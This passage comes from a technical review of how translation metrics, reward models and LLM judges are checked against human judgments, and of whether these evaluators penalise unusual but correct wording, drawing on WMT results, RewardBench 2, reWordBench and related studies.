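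Correlations over small groups of systems can also be close to meaningless. For German-to-English translation, BLEU's correlation with human judgments was strongly positive over the systems ranked second to fifth but strongly negative over those ranked first to fourth. The four best systems were so close in quality that chance may have decided their order.

Researchers mostly use metrics to decide which of two systems is better, so Mathur and colleagues also examined 1,362 pairs of systems. When one system's BLEU score was higher by a statistically significant margin of up to 3 points, people saw no significant difference in more than half of the pairs. When the BLEU scores did not differ significantly, people preferred one of the two systems about half the time. Other metrics made fewer errors, but more than half of the errors made by each of the five metrics compared were common to all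 five.

Mathur and colleagues take these common errors as evidence of common biases. All five metrics compared the output with the same reference, so they could all have underrated an unusual but correct system. But the human ratings are also noisy, and whenever people picked the wrong system by chance, every accurate metric would appear to have made the same error. Under either explanation, agreement among several metrics is weaker evidence than it seems.

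*Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (Marie, Fujita and Rubino, 2021) examined 769 papers from 2010 to 2020 and found that more and more of them relied on BLEU alone, despite these problems. By 2020, researchers had proposed at least 108 supposedly better metrics. A method that produced good but unusual translations would have looked like a failure in a paper that reported only BLEU.

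### Whose judgment counts

Human raters can also penalize unusual translations, which makes their scores an imperfect standard for checking metrics. At WMT 2019, German-to-English raters compared each output with a reference translation. They scored a second human translation in the same way, and the best machine system appeared to match it. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) argues that the second human translation may have lost points for differing from the reference, which would be the same kind of error that BLEU makes.

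Human translations can also deserve low scores, so a metric that ranks a machine above a human translator is not necessarily wrong. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) notes that the best English-to-Czech system of 2018 significantly outperformed the human reference, but that the evaluation's organizers had received several complaints about badly formed references.

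Human judgments also depend on the raters' expertise. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) reassessed a Microsoft system that was said to have reached human quality. Professional translators agreed with each other more than non-experts did, and saw a wider gap between human and machine translations. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag and colleagues, 2021) used professional translators on a larger scale, having them mark individual errors under a scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). The resulting ranking of systems differed substantially from the one based on crowd workers' ratings, and it placed human translations above machine ones. Earlier studies may therefore have scored metrics highly for agreeing with raters who undervalued human translations.

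In MQM, a translation usually loses one point for a minor error and five for a major one, so two minor errors and one major error give a score of −7. Raters have to point to a specific mistake and can't mark down a sentence just for sounding unfamiliar, which should protect unusual translations to some extent. But the highest possible score is zero, and a brilliant solution to a difficult passage gets the same zero as a flat but correct one. A metric that prefers the flat version can therefore still agree perfectly with the experts. This matters most for literary texts.

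### Agreement on systems and on single sentences

*To Ship or Not to Ship* (Kocmi et al., 2021) introduced pairwise accuracy, a simpler measure than correlation. It is the share of system pairs that a metric and people rank the same way. Twenty systems form 190 pairs, so a metric that agrees with people on 152 of them has a pairwise accuracy of 80%. WMT used this measure from 2021 to 2023, then switched to a version that also accounts for statistical certainty. For each pair, the metric's scores and the human scores each give a p-value for the difference between the two systems. The metric's result for that pair is 1 minus the gap between the p-values, so p-values of 0.30 and 0.02 give 0.72.

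At the segment level, a metric compares individual translations of the same source text, with ties allowed. Segments used to be single sentences, but recent WMT tests use paragraphs. A metric that compares systems accurately doesn't necessarily compare segments accurately. In results that Tan and Monz collected for the 2022 competition, the language model PaLM, prompted as a judge, picked the better system in 90.1% of pairs but had a segment-level accuracy of only 50.8%. MetricX, a metric trained on human ratings, was less accurate on systems (85.0%) but more accurate on segments (58.8%).

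The gap was just as clear in 2025. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, tested dozens of evaluators, and these are some of their average scores over the 14 language pairs that had references:

| Evaluator | What it sees besides the translation | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 as a judge | source | .849 | .489 |
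| YiSi-1 | reference | .791 | .558 |
| BLEU | reference | .770 | .543 |
| COMET-22 | source and reference | .709 | .539 |
| CometKiwi | source | .526 | .484 |
| Sentinel-cand | nothing | .572 | .494 |
| Sentinel-src | source only, without the translation | .509 | .193 |

System scores average out a metric's random errors. They also average out its mistakes about unusual translations if all systems produce about the same number of them. Segment-level agreement avoids this averaging, but unusual translations are still a small part of the total. If one of 20 systems translates unusually, only 19 of the 190 pairwise comparisons for each text include it, so a metric could get all 19 wrong and still agree with human judgments 90% of the time.

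The older metrics' lead at the segment level surprised the organizers, because trained metrics had recently done better. They suggested several possible causes, including harder and longer texts and a wider range of languages, but did not settle on one. A metric's agreement with people clearly depends on the test and the choice of translation systems as well as on the metric. Some developers had trained their systems to score well on particular metrics. When Lavie and colleagues left out systems likely to have been trained this way, COMET-22's system-level score rose from .709 to .770, while BLEU's hardly changed.

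### Metrics that see too little

The two "sentinel" metrics in the table are deliberately given too little information to judge a translation. Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024) designed such metrics in *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* to check the competition itself. Sentinel-cand takes only the translation as input, so it can't check whether the meaning is right. Sentinel-src takes only the source text, so it can at best estimate how hard the text is to translate. If either ranks high, the competition rewards something other than the ability to judge translations.

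Sentinel-src benefits when a test compares translations of different texts, because hard texts tend to get worse translations. In a comparison on 2024 data, *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) found that Sentinel-src ranked 13th by one measure of segment-level agreement and 25th by three others. WMT now compares only translations of the same text, which removes this advantage.

Sentinel-cand is harder to dismiss, because the same comparison placed it anywhere from 6th to 16th, and in 2025 it slightly outscored GPT-4.1 at the segment level. It had learned from earlier ratings what well-rated translations tend to look like. Perrella and colleagues suspect that leading metrics also rely on spurious correlations of this kind in their training data. If they do, a correct translation that doesn't look like the well-rated ones would score too low. A more innocent explanation is that bad translations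 often contain broken grammar or nonsense that a reader can spot without the source. The sentinel results show that a metric can agree fairly well with people by judging appearance alone, but they don't show how much COMET or GPT-4.1 relies on it.

One 2025 entrant, UvA-MT, came close to using predictability as a score. It rated each translation by its average token likelihood under a language model that had been adjusted so that its probabilities would better reflect quality. It reached .464 at the segment level and .466 at the system level, where it scored below Sentinel-src, a metric that is not given the translations. Predictable wording alone was therefore a poor guide to which systems people preferred, though other metrics may still be biased toward it.

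### Can metrics match human raters?

Some metrics now agree closely with expert ratings. *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?* (Proietti, Perrella and Navigli, 2025) compared metrics with additional human annotators. In some settings, according to *Remedy-R* (Tan, Mitani and colleagues, 2025), metrics agreed with the ratings better than expert annotators did. This is a real achievement, but it is easier than it sounds because human annotators are inconsistent. A metric that has learned the average rater's habits can predict a new rating better than another individual can. Those habits may include a preference for familiar wording.

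Metrics still do much worse than people on some outputs that are rare in their training data. In 2025, several systems that were supposed to translate into Egyptian Arabic produced Modern Standard Arabic instead, and human raters often scored these translations below 10 out of 100. Lavie and colleagues tested how well each metric could identify such failures, using a measure that penalizes both missed failures and false alarms. A second human annotator scored 98%, GPT-4.1 84% and Claude 4 77%. Claude 4 was only one point ahead of Sentinel-src, which scored 76% without access to the translations.

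The wrong answer here was the more typical one, since Modern Standard Arabic dominates formal writing. An evaluator that favors familiar text would make this mistake, but so would one that doesn't check the dialect. Whatever the cause, the evaluator accepted a wrong answer, and the error would barely affect an average over 14 language pairs.

### Human translations entered as systems

Human translations offer a more direct test, because translators who start from scratch often depart from the wording and sentence structure that machines choose. In 2025, people ranked the professional reference alone at the top in five language pairs, including English to Estonian and English to Icelandic. In Czech to German, they ranked it between 9th and 12th of 21. BLEU and similar metrics can't be tested on the reference, because it matches itself perfectly, but its quality affects the scores they give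 other translations. Lavie and colleagues compared language pairs where people ranked the reference at the top to three where they ranked it low. In the three low-ranked pairs, the system-level agreement of BLEU, chrF and YiSi-1 with people was about .15 to .16 lower. Several LLM judges that used no reference agreed with people more in those three pairs than in the top-ranked ones, some by nearly .2.

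A judge without a reference translation might still prefer machine-like text. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) prompted GPT-4.1 mini to list errors in fluency, accuracy and consistency, then added up their severities. Human translations made by correcting machine output had an average rank of 1.3 across six language pairs, better than any machine system. Human translations written from scratch had an average rank of 13.3 across seven pairs. Two pairs, Czech to German and Czech to Vietnamese, had both kinds, and in each the corrected machine output ranked first and the translation from scratch ranked 15th.

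Kim and colleagues offer two explanations. FACET may reward polished work over first drafts, or it may tolerate translations that stay close to the source's structure and penalize freer ones. They had no human scores to decide between the two. The 2025 results give some hints, though they cover different texts and systems. People rated the Czech-to-German reference as middling, so a middling rank could be fair for that pair. FACET's ranks of 8th and 9th for Icelandic and Estonian look more suspicious because people had ranked the human translation first, though machine systems may have improved since then.

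According to WMT (2026), the references in the 2026 competition are corrected machine translations or synthetic translations, whereas professionals wrote the 2025 references from scratch. Metrics that reward closeness to a reference will probably favor machine-like wording even more, and translations written from scratch will be further from the reference than before.

Another approach is to test metrics only on translations in which experts found no errors, which holds quality roughly constant. In *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?*, Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues (2024) tested whether metrics could recognize these translations and found that the metrics often over- or underestimated quality. In 2026, WMT added a task in which evaluators must label each segment as error-free or not, so rejecting an error-free segment counts as a mistake. But the official result is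 one figure for all segments. To detect a bias against unusual translations, researchers would have to compare how often evaluators reject error-free translations with common and uncommon wording.

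## Reward models and LLM judges checked against human judgments

Developers usually test a reward model by giving it several responses to one prompt and checking whether it scores the best one highest. The share of prompts on which it does so is its ranking accuracy. As with translation metrics, a high average can hide consistent errors on a rare kind of response. Ranking accuracy also doesn't reliably predict which reward model will train the best language model.

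### What a benchmark score averages

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts in six domains: factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several correct answers. In the first five, each prompt has one response that counts as correct and three that do not, so random guessing would score 25%. The final score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores.

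The labels come from several sources. Programs checked whether a response followed a precise instruction, such as avoiding the letter "u", and people verified every mathematics example. For factual accuracy, two language models judged each response independently, and the researchers labeled it only if both agreed. This excludes many doubtful labels, but it could also exclude accurate responses that one model misjudged because they were unusual. If both models misjudged such a response, the benchmark would treat it as wrong.

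Gehrmann criticizes reward-model benchmarks for ignoring calibration, meaning whether the size of a score difference reflects the size of the difference in quality. The sixth domain, called Ties, is a partial exception. One of its questions is to name a color of the rainbow. A reward model does well if it scores every correct color above every wrong answer and the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring correct answers.

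Ties comes closer than the other domains to testing for a bias against unusual answers, but a biased reward model could still pass. Suppose a model gives "red" and "blue" a 5, "indigo" a 3 and "brown" a 0. It meets both conditions, yet by the Bradley-Terry formula it prefers "red" to "indigo" with probability 88%. Ties also makes up only a sixth of the final score. The top-ranked model, from the Skywork series, scored 84.1 overall and 81.2 on Ties, while the third-ranked model, an LLM judge, scored 80.5 overall and 90.6 on Ties.

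### Does a high score predict good training results?

Benchmark scores predict best-of-N results fairly well. *RM-Bench* (2024) found that reward models with higher scores on its test also picked better answers to mathematics and coding problems. Malik and colleagues had a language model write 16 answers to each prompt from seven other tests, and 113 reward models chose among them. A reward model's benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the average result of its choices. Ties scores correlated less strongly with these results, because none of the seven tests directly measures how an evaluator treats equally valid answers.

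The results of training with a reward model are harder to predict. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that, among top reward models, scores on the first version of RewardBench correlated negatively with the quality of the models trained with them. According to Gehrmann, the same research found that pessimistic scores, which emphasize a reward model's weak results, predicted training outcomes better than averages did.

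Malik and colleagues trained the same language model with each of 17 reward models. Results improved at first as the reward models' benchmark scores rose, then leveled off. Reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good language models. Some top-scoring reward models hardly helped. These were built from a different language model than the one being trained, or had learned from different kinds of prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own language model.

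Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* that creative-writing models trained with a more accurate judge often wrote worse than those trained with a less accurate one. They trained a large judge on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories to predict which story in each pair had more votes. It agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs. They then used this judge as their standard of quality and trained smaller judges to imitate it. Some of the smaller judges reasoned before choosing a story, while others answered immediately.

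The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size than the judges that answered immediately, but the language models they trained to write stories were worse in seven of eight comparisons. In one experiment, where all the judges and writers had 4 billion parameters, the model trained by the reasoning judge peaked at 803 on a rating scale calculated from wins and losses, then fell to 501. The model trained by the other judge peaked at 961.

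These ratings come from the large judge, which may share weaknesses with the smaller judges that also answer immediately. The two types of judge also learned by different methods, and a limited follow-up with another judge was inconclusive. Still, the experiment illustrates a general problem. The researchers measured the judges' accuracy on stories written by people, but in training the judges had to compare stories written by a language model that kept changing.

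### Why some errors matter more in training

Ranking accuracy also counts every error equally, but Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) show mathematically in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that errors can have very different effects on training. In the simplest version of their analysis, training strengthens an output in proportion to its current probability times how far its reward exceeds the average.

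Suppose a model gives a mediocre answer worth 0.5 with probability 30%, an excellent answer worth 1 with probability 1%, and worthless answers otherwise. The push toward each answer is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward, which is 0.16. That is 0.30 × 0.34 = 0.102 for the mediocre answer and 0.01 × 0.84 = 0.0084 for the excellent one, so the mediocre answer initially gains about twelve times as fast, even though every reward is correct. If the evaluator wrongly gives the mediocre answer 0, the average drops to 0.01. The error helps here because the push toward the excellent answer rises to 0.0099, while the push toward the mediocre one becomes negative.

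By the same reasoning, an error about a very improbable output hardly affects training, because the model almost never writes it. Falsely rejecting a rare, excellent answer can therefore be harmless for a while, since even a perfect evaluator would not have made the answer common by then. This guarantee weakens rapidly as training gets longer, and the proof assumes a simplified model with a single prompt. The guarantee also doesn't apply to best-of-N selection, where the model has already written the excellent answer and a rejection discards it.

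Shang and colleagues designed versions of ranking accuracy that account for the harm of each error. These usually predicted training results better than plain accuracy, though sometimes still weakly. But a measure can predict training results well while giving little weight to errors about very rare outputs, so it could miss a bias against unusual work.

### Metrics and language models on each other's tests

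Researchers seldom test translation metrics on reward-model benchmarks or the reverse. Gehrmann searched the titles and abstracts of cited papers for words such as "metric" and "reward" and found that fewer than 10% of citations crossed between the two fields. These counts are rough, but reward-model papers cited their own field especially often, with almost 40% of their citations going to other work on rewards or reinforcement learning.

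Gehrmann then ran two small tests. The first used pairs of translations that people had rated almost equally, and evaluators had to pick the one with the higher rating. CometKiwi, the translation metric from 2022, has only 550 million parameters, yet it beat GPT-4o when the translations were not in English:

| Translation | GPT-4o correct | CometKiwi correct |
|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | 80% | 86% |
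| English to German | 61% | 68% |
| German to English | 71% | 59% |
| Chinese to English | 77% | 59% |

All the scores are whole percentages, which would fit a test with 100 pairs in each direction. If so, a lead of six or seven points could easily be chance, but CometKiwi's 18-point deficit on Chinese to English probably isn't. The results show that reward-model researchers should include existing metrics in their comparisons. The test did not separate unusual translations from common ones, so it doesn't show which evaluator is fairer to unusual ones.

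In the second test, language models judged 7,793 summaries on whether the original article supported them. A metric trained on data from the same collection correlated with the human labels at 0.59, compared with 0.50 for the best language model. The reasoning models Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed with each other 89% of the time, compared with 73% for human raters.

No language model in the test matched the human labels more than 74% of the time, so high agreement between two models doesn't show that they judge as humans do. Two models that are each right 72% of the time and make independent mistakes would agree in only about 60% of cases. The reasoning models agreed more often than that, so they must have differed from the human labels mostly in the same cases. Gehrmann concludes that they rely on similar features of the text.

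Some of these departures may be human mistakes. If raters make mistakes independently, 73% agreement means that each is right about 84% of the time, so even a perfect evaluator would match one rater's labels only that often. The test also doesn't show whether the models' shared errors involved unusual summaries. It does show that checking one model's judgment against a second model's may add little, since the second may well make the same mistake.

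### Rating answers to open-ended questions

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested evaluators on prompts that have many good answers, such as a request for a metaphor about time. They chose 50 prompts based on real chatbot conversations and pooled responses from many language models. For each prompt, they used software to sort the responses into 15 groups by similarity, then took one from each group. This made less common responses more likely to be included than they would have been with random sampling.

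Each of the resulting 750 responses received 25 human ratings from 1 to 5. The researchers also formed 500 pairs and asked 25 people per pair which response was better, for a total of 31,250 judgments. They compared these with three types of automatic score:

- the perplexity that each of 56 language models gave a response, with lower perplexity counting as better;
- the scores of 6 reward models;
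- the ratings of 4 LLM judges, which were really two models, GPT-4o and Prometheus, each with two sets of grading instructions.

Across all 750 responses, the average correlation with human ratings was 0.36 for perplexity, 0.33 for reward models and 0.31 for LLM judges. The correlations were usually lower among responses of similar quality, and often lower among those that raters disagreed on most. Jiang and colleagues argue that reward models fail to give equally good responses equal scores, and that training therefore pushes language models toward only one of them.

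That may be true, but a fall in correlation is weak evidence for it. An evaluator that is typically off by half a point can easily tell a response that deserves a 2 from one that deserves a 5, but it will often misorder two that deserve 3.9 and 4.1. When responses are closer in quality, the correlation therefore falls even if the evaluator's errors are no larger, an effect statisticians call range restriction.

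The size of the effect is easy to estimate. Let *r* be the correlation over all responses, and let *u* be the spread (standard deviation) of human ratings in a subset divided by the spread in the full set. If the evaluator's errors are equally large at every level of quality, the expected correlation in the subset is

r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Suppose the average human ratings follow a bell curve and a researcher keeps the 40% of responses with the most similar ratings. Their spread is about 0.30 times the original. A correlation of 0.33 should then fall to 0.10, even if the evaluator treats common and unusual responses exactly alike. The reward models' correlation did fall to 0.10. The table compares the formula's predictions with the measured averages:

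| Responses kept | Perplexity, expected / measured | Reward models, expected / measured | LLM judges, expected / measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest 80% | .25 / .25 | .23 / .18 | .21 / .16 |
| Closest 60% | .18 / .24 | .16 / .18 | .15 / .14 |
| Closest 40% | .11 / .15 | .10 / .10 | .09 / .12 |

Some measured values are above the expected ones and some are below. Real ratings on a five-point scale won't follow a bell curve exactly, but range restriction alone can explain drops of about this size.

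A second way of choosing similar responses supports this explanation. When the researchers took the closest 40% separately for each prompt, the reward models' correlation fell only from 0.33 to 0.30. The subset probably still covered a wide range of ratings, because the responses to one prompt could all be rated near 3 and those to another near 4. An evaluator can also raise its correlation across prompts by predicting which prompts tend to get good responses, the same advantage that Sentinel-src had in translation.

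The outlier effect in translation is the reverse of range restriction. A few terrible systems widen the range of quality, which raises a metric's correlation with human judgments. Range restriction may also help explain why benchmark scores predict so little among the best reward models, though it would not by itself turn a positive correlation negative.

Correlation would also fall whether an evaluator overrated or underrated unusual responses. To detect a penalty, researchers would have to compare the scores it gives to common and unusual responses that people rated equally. Jiang and colleagues' data should allow this, because the number of responses in each group indicates how common that kind of answer was. Correlation can't test their claim that reward models give unequal scores to equally good responses, because multiplying all of an evaluator's scores by ten would make those differences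 ten times larger without changing its correlation with human ratings. That claim needs a different test, like the one in the Ties domain.

### When the raters disagree

Range restriction also affects the contested responses. A response with an average rating near 1 or 5 can't be strongly contested, so the most contested ones tend to have similar averages. Those averages are also imprecise. If 25 people spread their ratings evenly from 1 to 5, the average is 3, with a standard error of about 0.28 points. For both reasons, even an excellent evaluator would agree less closely with the human averages on contested responses.

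The results depend heavily on how the researchers defined disagreement. When they picked the 30 most contested responses by entropy, which is highest when ratings are spread evenly over the five grades, the reward models' average correlation was −0.07. It was 0.38, higher than on the full set, when they picked them by the share of raters who did not choose the most common grade. With only 30 responses, chance can shift a correlation by about 0.35 in either direction. Jiang and colleagues describe their findings as consistent across definitions, but these figures don't support that for reward models.

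### Predictable text and human preferences

The perplexity results are more relevant to novelty, because perplexity measures how predictable a response is. In the paired comparisons, perplexity scores from all 56 language models agreed more closely with human judgments than five of the six reward models and all four LLM judges did. The lowest correlation for perplexity was 0.31, while the highest among those five reward models was 0.25. The sixth reward model, from the Tulu series, reached 0.40.

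People therefore tended to prefer the more predictable response in each pair. The ratings are the only measure of quality here, so they can't show whether that response was usually better or just more familiar. Length may also explain some of the preference, because longer responses often have lower perplexity per token and may contain more useful detail.

The five weaker reward models clearly measured something other than predictability, or they would have matched human preferences better. But a reward model that reproduced these preferences perfectly would still favor predictable responses, with a correlation between 0.31 and 0.46 depending on which language model measured predictability.

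## Experiments that change the wording and keep the meaning

Researchers can isolate the effect of wording by rewording a text without changing its meaning and scoring both versions with the same evaluator. Any difference in score then comes from the wording, whereas two responses to the same prompt usually differ in content too. A single difference may be accidental, so researchers need to check whether unusual wordings score lower on average.

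### References rewritten by hand

Translation researchers can also reword the reference and leave the outputs unchanged. Freitag, Grangier and Caswell did this in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, using 22 systems from the WMT 2019 English-to-German competition. They suspected that ordinary references favor "translationese", the source-like style that translators produce when they translate a sentence phrase by phrase.

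In a trial on 100 sentences, linguists who were told only to paraphrase the references changed little. The researchers then told them to change as much as possible, for example by starting the sentence at a different point, and to write their version without looking at the original. One headline was "The Bells of St. Martin's Fall Silent as Churches in Harlem Struggle." The ordinary German reference keeps this order, while one paraphrase means "The problems in Harlem's churches silence the bells of St. Martin's."

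With the paraphrased references, BLEU scores fell by about two thirds. Facebook's system, which people had rated highest, dropped from 43.6 to 15.1 on a scale of 0 to 100. But BLEU's ranking of the systems moved closer to people's. Among the seven systems that people rated highest, Facebook's rose from sixth to first. Across all 22 systems, BLEU's ranking matched people's on about 207 of the 231 pairs, up from 199. On the previous year's systems, agreement rose by about eight percentage points, to roughly 95%.

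The matching words help explain why. With ordinary references, the four-token sequence that Facebook's system matched most often, 28 times, was ", sagte er." (", he said."). Such matches depend on keeping the source's sentence structure. With paraphrased references, the most frequent matches were phrases such as "Wheeling, West Virginia" and the German for "7.5 magnitude earthquake", which carry more of the meaning.

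Adding more references helped far less. The researchers had ten other professionals translate the whole test again, and BLEU scores using both translations as references agreed with people on about 202 pairs. Adding two sets of paraphrases left that number unchanged. BLEU counts a run of words as a match if any reference contains it, and most runs that matched a paraphrase also matched an ordinary reference, so the source-like wording kept its advantage. BLEU's developers relied on several translators with different styles to even out such effects, but this fails if the translators share the same habits.

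The clearest evidence of a penalty comes from three systems the researchers built for comparison. The first trained only on existing pairs of English and German sentences. The second added automatic post-editing, in which another model rewrites the output as more natural German. The third used back-translation, so it also trained on original German text paired with machine translations into English.

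| System | Human rating | BLEU, ordinary reference | BLEU, paraphrased reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs only | 84.5 | 39.4 | 12.5 |
| With automatic post-editing | 86.1 | 34.6 | 12.7 |
| With back-translation | 87.8 | 37.9 | 12.9 |

BLEU ranked the worst system first when it used the ordinary reference. Post-editing raised the human rating by 1.6 points and lowered the BLEU score by 4.8, so BLEU was biased against the more natural German. The researchers ask whether the field has discarded methods that improved translation, as critics of BLEU already suspected in 2006.

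The paraphrased references rank the three systems correctly, but by margins of only 0.2 points. They may also be biased, since a reference that departs as far as possible from the source could favor free translations, just as an ordinary reference favors literal ones. Raters also scored the paraphrases lower for accuracy than the original references, 81.8 against 85.3. The researchers suspect that some of this gap arises because a translation that follows the source's order is easier to check. If so, human ratings also slightly favor translationese.

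BERTScore and YiSi-1, which compare meanings instead of exact words, also agreed with human judgments more often when the references were paraphrases, so the wording of the references still affected their scores.

### What learned metrics forgive

Learned metrics should tolerate synonyms better than BLEU does. *ACES* (Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou, 2022) tests whether they do, using 36,476 items in 146 language pairs. Each item has a source sentence, a reference, a good translation and a wrong one, and a metric passes if it scores the good translation higher.

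Some items come in two versions, with different wording in the good translation. In one item, the reference describes a dinosaur with "claws" and the wrong translation has "crumbs". The good translation has "claws" in one version and "talons" in the other. Metrics that rely on a reference passed less often when the good translation used a synonym. Their pass rate fell by 11 percentage points on items with invented content like the "crumbs", by 16 on overly literal translations and by 22 on untranslated words. Metrics that use no reference did slightly better with the synonyms, so the reference-based metrics' pass rate fell because the synonyms differed from the reference, not because they were harder to judge.

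A wrong translation can also outscore a good one by staying close to the reference. In one test item, a man speaks in Oslo in 1932 and in Zurich in 1936. The wrong translation swaps the two cities but otherwise repeats the reference almost word for word, while the good one rephrases it. On such items, metrics that use a reference scored the good translation higher about 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. Metrics that don't use a reference did so about 62% of the time.

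More tolerance for rewording has a cost, because some errors show up mainly in the wording. The table gives the average share of items passed for four kinds of error:

| What is wrong with the bad translation | BLEU | COMET-22 | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|
| A word is too specific ("BMW" for "car") | 8% | 85% | 87% |
| Part of the text is mistranslated | 35% | 77% | 80% |
| It adds content | 87% | 67% | 68% |
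| It is in a similar but wrong language | 83% | 34% | 32% |

BLEU does so badly in the first row because the wrong translation copies the reference except for one noun, while the good one is a paraphrase. In the last row, the wrong translation might be in Catalan when the target language is Spanish. COMET-22 usually scores it above the Spanish translation because it conveys the right meaning, even though the reference is in Spanish. BLEU scores it lower because few of its words match the reference. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the learned metrics because a person wrote the Catalan text and a machine wrote the Spanish one. CometKiwi also has no reference to show which language is wanted. Amrhein and colleagues chose many of these items to be difficult, so the percentages don't estimate how often metrics fail in ordinary use.

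In *ACES*, Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou (2023) repeated the test with newer metrics entered in the 2023 competition and found that those that use a reference translation still depended on word overlap with it.

Another set of items from 2022 tests typical meanings instead of typical wording. In one item, the reference translation is "What does 'stock' mean?", and the German source has a word that can only mean broth. The metric must choose between "vegetable stock" and "penny stock", which overlap equally with the reference. The word's more common meaning is correct in half of the items, and the rarer one in the other half. All 14 metrics in the comparison did better when the more common meaning was correct. COMET-22 passed 78% of those items and 52% of the items where the rarer meaning was correct, while CometKiwi passed 82% and 68%.

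Part of this gap could arise because the metrics handle source words for rarer meanings less accurately. That can't explain the result for BERTScore, which compares a translation only with the reference and doesn't use the source. It passed 61% of the items where the common sense was right and 39% of those where the rarer one was, so it tended to favor the common sense in both cases.

### Rewording chatbot answers

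Most chatbot answers have no reference, so researchers have to reword the answers. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) starts from the first version of RewardBench, in which an evaluator must prefer the better of two answers, and applies 28 changes that should not affect which answer is better. Some add harmless text or symbols, others imitate everyday noise such as typing errors, and a few apply only to code, mathematics or safety questions. For the paraphrase test, the language model Llama 3 rewrote the question and both answers. For example, "Name two animal species that live in the ocean" became "Identify two species of animals that inhabit the sea."

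Wu and colleagues tested seven reward models and three LLM judges that ranked near the top of RewardBench in December 2024. Paraphrasing cost most of them between 8 and 16 percentage points of accuracy. These are some results for one reward model and one judge, both from the developer Skywork:

| Change | Reward model, before and after | LLM judge, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase of question and answers | 91% → 75% | 92% → 82% |
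| Typing errors in 30% of words | 91% → 87% | 92% → 90% |
| Swapped answer formats in mathematics | 95% → 73% | 97% → 83% |
| "Bad" after each line of correct code, "good" after each line of wrong code | 93% → 22% | 99% → 42% |
| "Bad" after each line of both | 93% → 93% | 99% → 99% |

The mathematics result does show a preference for the familiar. In RewardBench, every correct solution has its final answer in a box, and every wrong one has it under the heading "Answer". When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, the reward model gave correct solutions lower scores and wrong ones higher scores. It had apparently learned to treat the usual format as a sign of correctness.

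The paraphrase result is harder to interpret because Llama 3 rewrote both answers. Suppose an evaluator gives the better answer a 6 and the worse one a 4, and takes 3 points off any answer in unusual words. The scores drop to 3 and 1, but the better answer still wins, so accuracy doesn't change. If rewording instead raises or lowers each score by 1.5 points at random, the better answer loses a quarter of the time, even though the average change is zero. Accuracy on reWordBench therefore falls when an evaluator is erratic, but can stay the same when it penalizes all unusual wording equally. For the same reason, the small losses from typing errors don't prove that an evaluator is fair.

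Llama 3 may also have made many answers more predictable rather than more unusual, because a language model tends to write what it finds probable. It may have smoothed out a clumsy phrase in the worse answer or introduced a mistake into the better one, and then even a perfect evaluator would lose some accuracy. Wu and colleagues checked a small sample by hand but acknowledge that nothing guarantees equal meaning. A test for a penalty on unusual wording would reword only one answer in each pair, have people confirm that it is still as good, and measure whether the score falls more when the new wording is less predictable.

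Training a reward model on paraphrases made it more consistent overall. On difficult chat questions, the training roughly halved the average loss of accuracy across all the changes, but the loss from paraphrasing fell only from 6.6 points to 6.4.

### Why the design of a reward model matters

How sensitive a reward model is to wording depends partly on how it calculates the score. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared two designs that can start from the same language model and learn from the same preferences. An explicit reward model, the usual design, calculates the score from the network's internal representation of the whole answer. An implicit reward model uses the probability of the answer's exact tokens:

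reward = β × ln[probability after training / probability before training]

Suppose a language model answers a question with "Yes" or "No" 40% of the time each, and with "Sure" or "Nope" 10% of the time each. It then trains on a comparison in which "Yes" beat "No". This might raise "Yes" to 67% and lower "No" to 17%. "Sure" and "Nope" both drop to 8%, because probabilities have to add up to 100% and nothing in the comparison separates these two words. With β at 1, the rewards are:

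| Answer | Probability before | Probability after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 40% | 67% | 0.5 |
| Sure | 10% | 8% | −0.2 |
| Nope | 10% | 8% | −0.2 |
| No | 40% | 17% | −0.9 |

"Sure" means the same as "Yes" but scores lower, and "Nope" scores higher than "No". The unfamiliar wordings score exactly halfway between the familiar ones, as they would under complete shrinkage toward the average. Razin and colleagues proved that an implicit reward model can do no better than guess between two answers it never saw in training, provided the answers are one token long and the network's internal representations are held fixed. An explicit reward model can do better if the representations of "Yes" and "Sure" are similar.

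With longer answers, an implicit model can do worse than chance. When training raises the probability of a word, it takes probability from other words that could stand in the same place, often synonyms. Razin and colleagues tested this with prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. They wrote four answers that agree and four that disagree, and trained explicit and implicit models to prefer the first four. Both kinds learned to rank these answers perfectly. On paraphrases of the same answers, the explicit models were still right every time, while the implicit ones were right about 2% of the time.

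The effect was smaller but still present in ordinary chat data. Razin and colleagues trained both designs on six language models and had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the test answers or translate them into French and Spanish. The explicit models also lost some accuracy on these versions but were usually more accurate than the implicit ones. When the subject changed from chat to mathematics and code, the implicit models did as well or better, so their weakness is specific to wording. An implicit model favors the particular wordings that were preferred in its training data. It doesn't favor predictable text in general, because the formula divides by the original probability.

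### Typical but wrong against unusual but right

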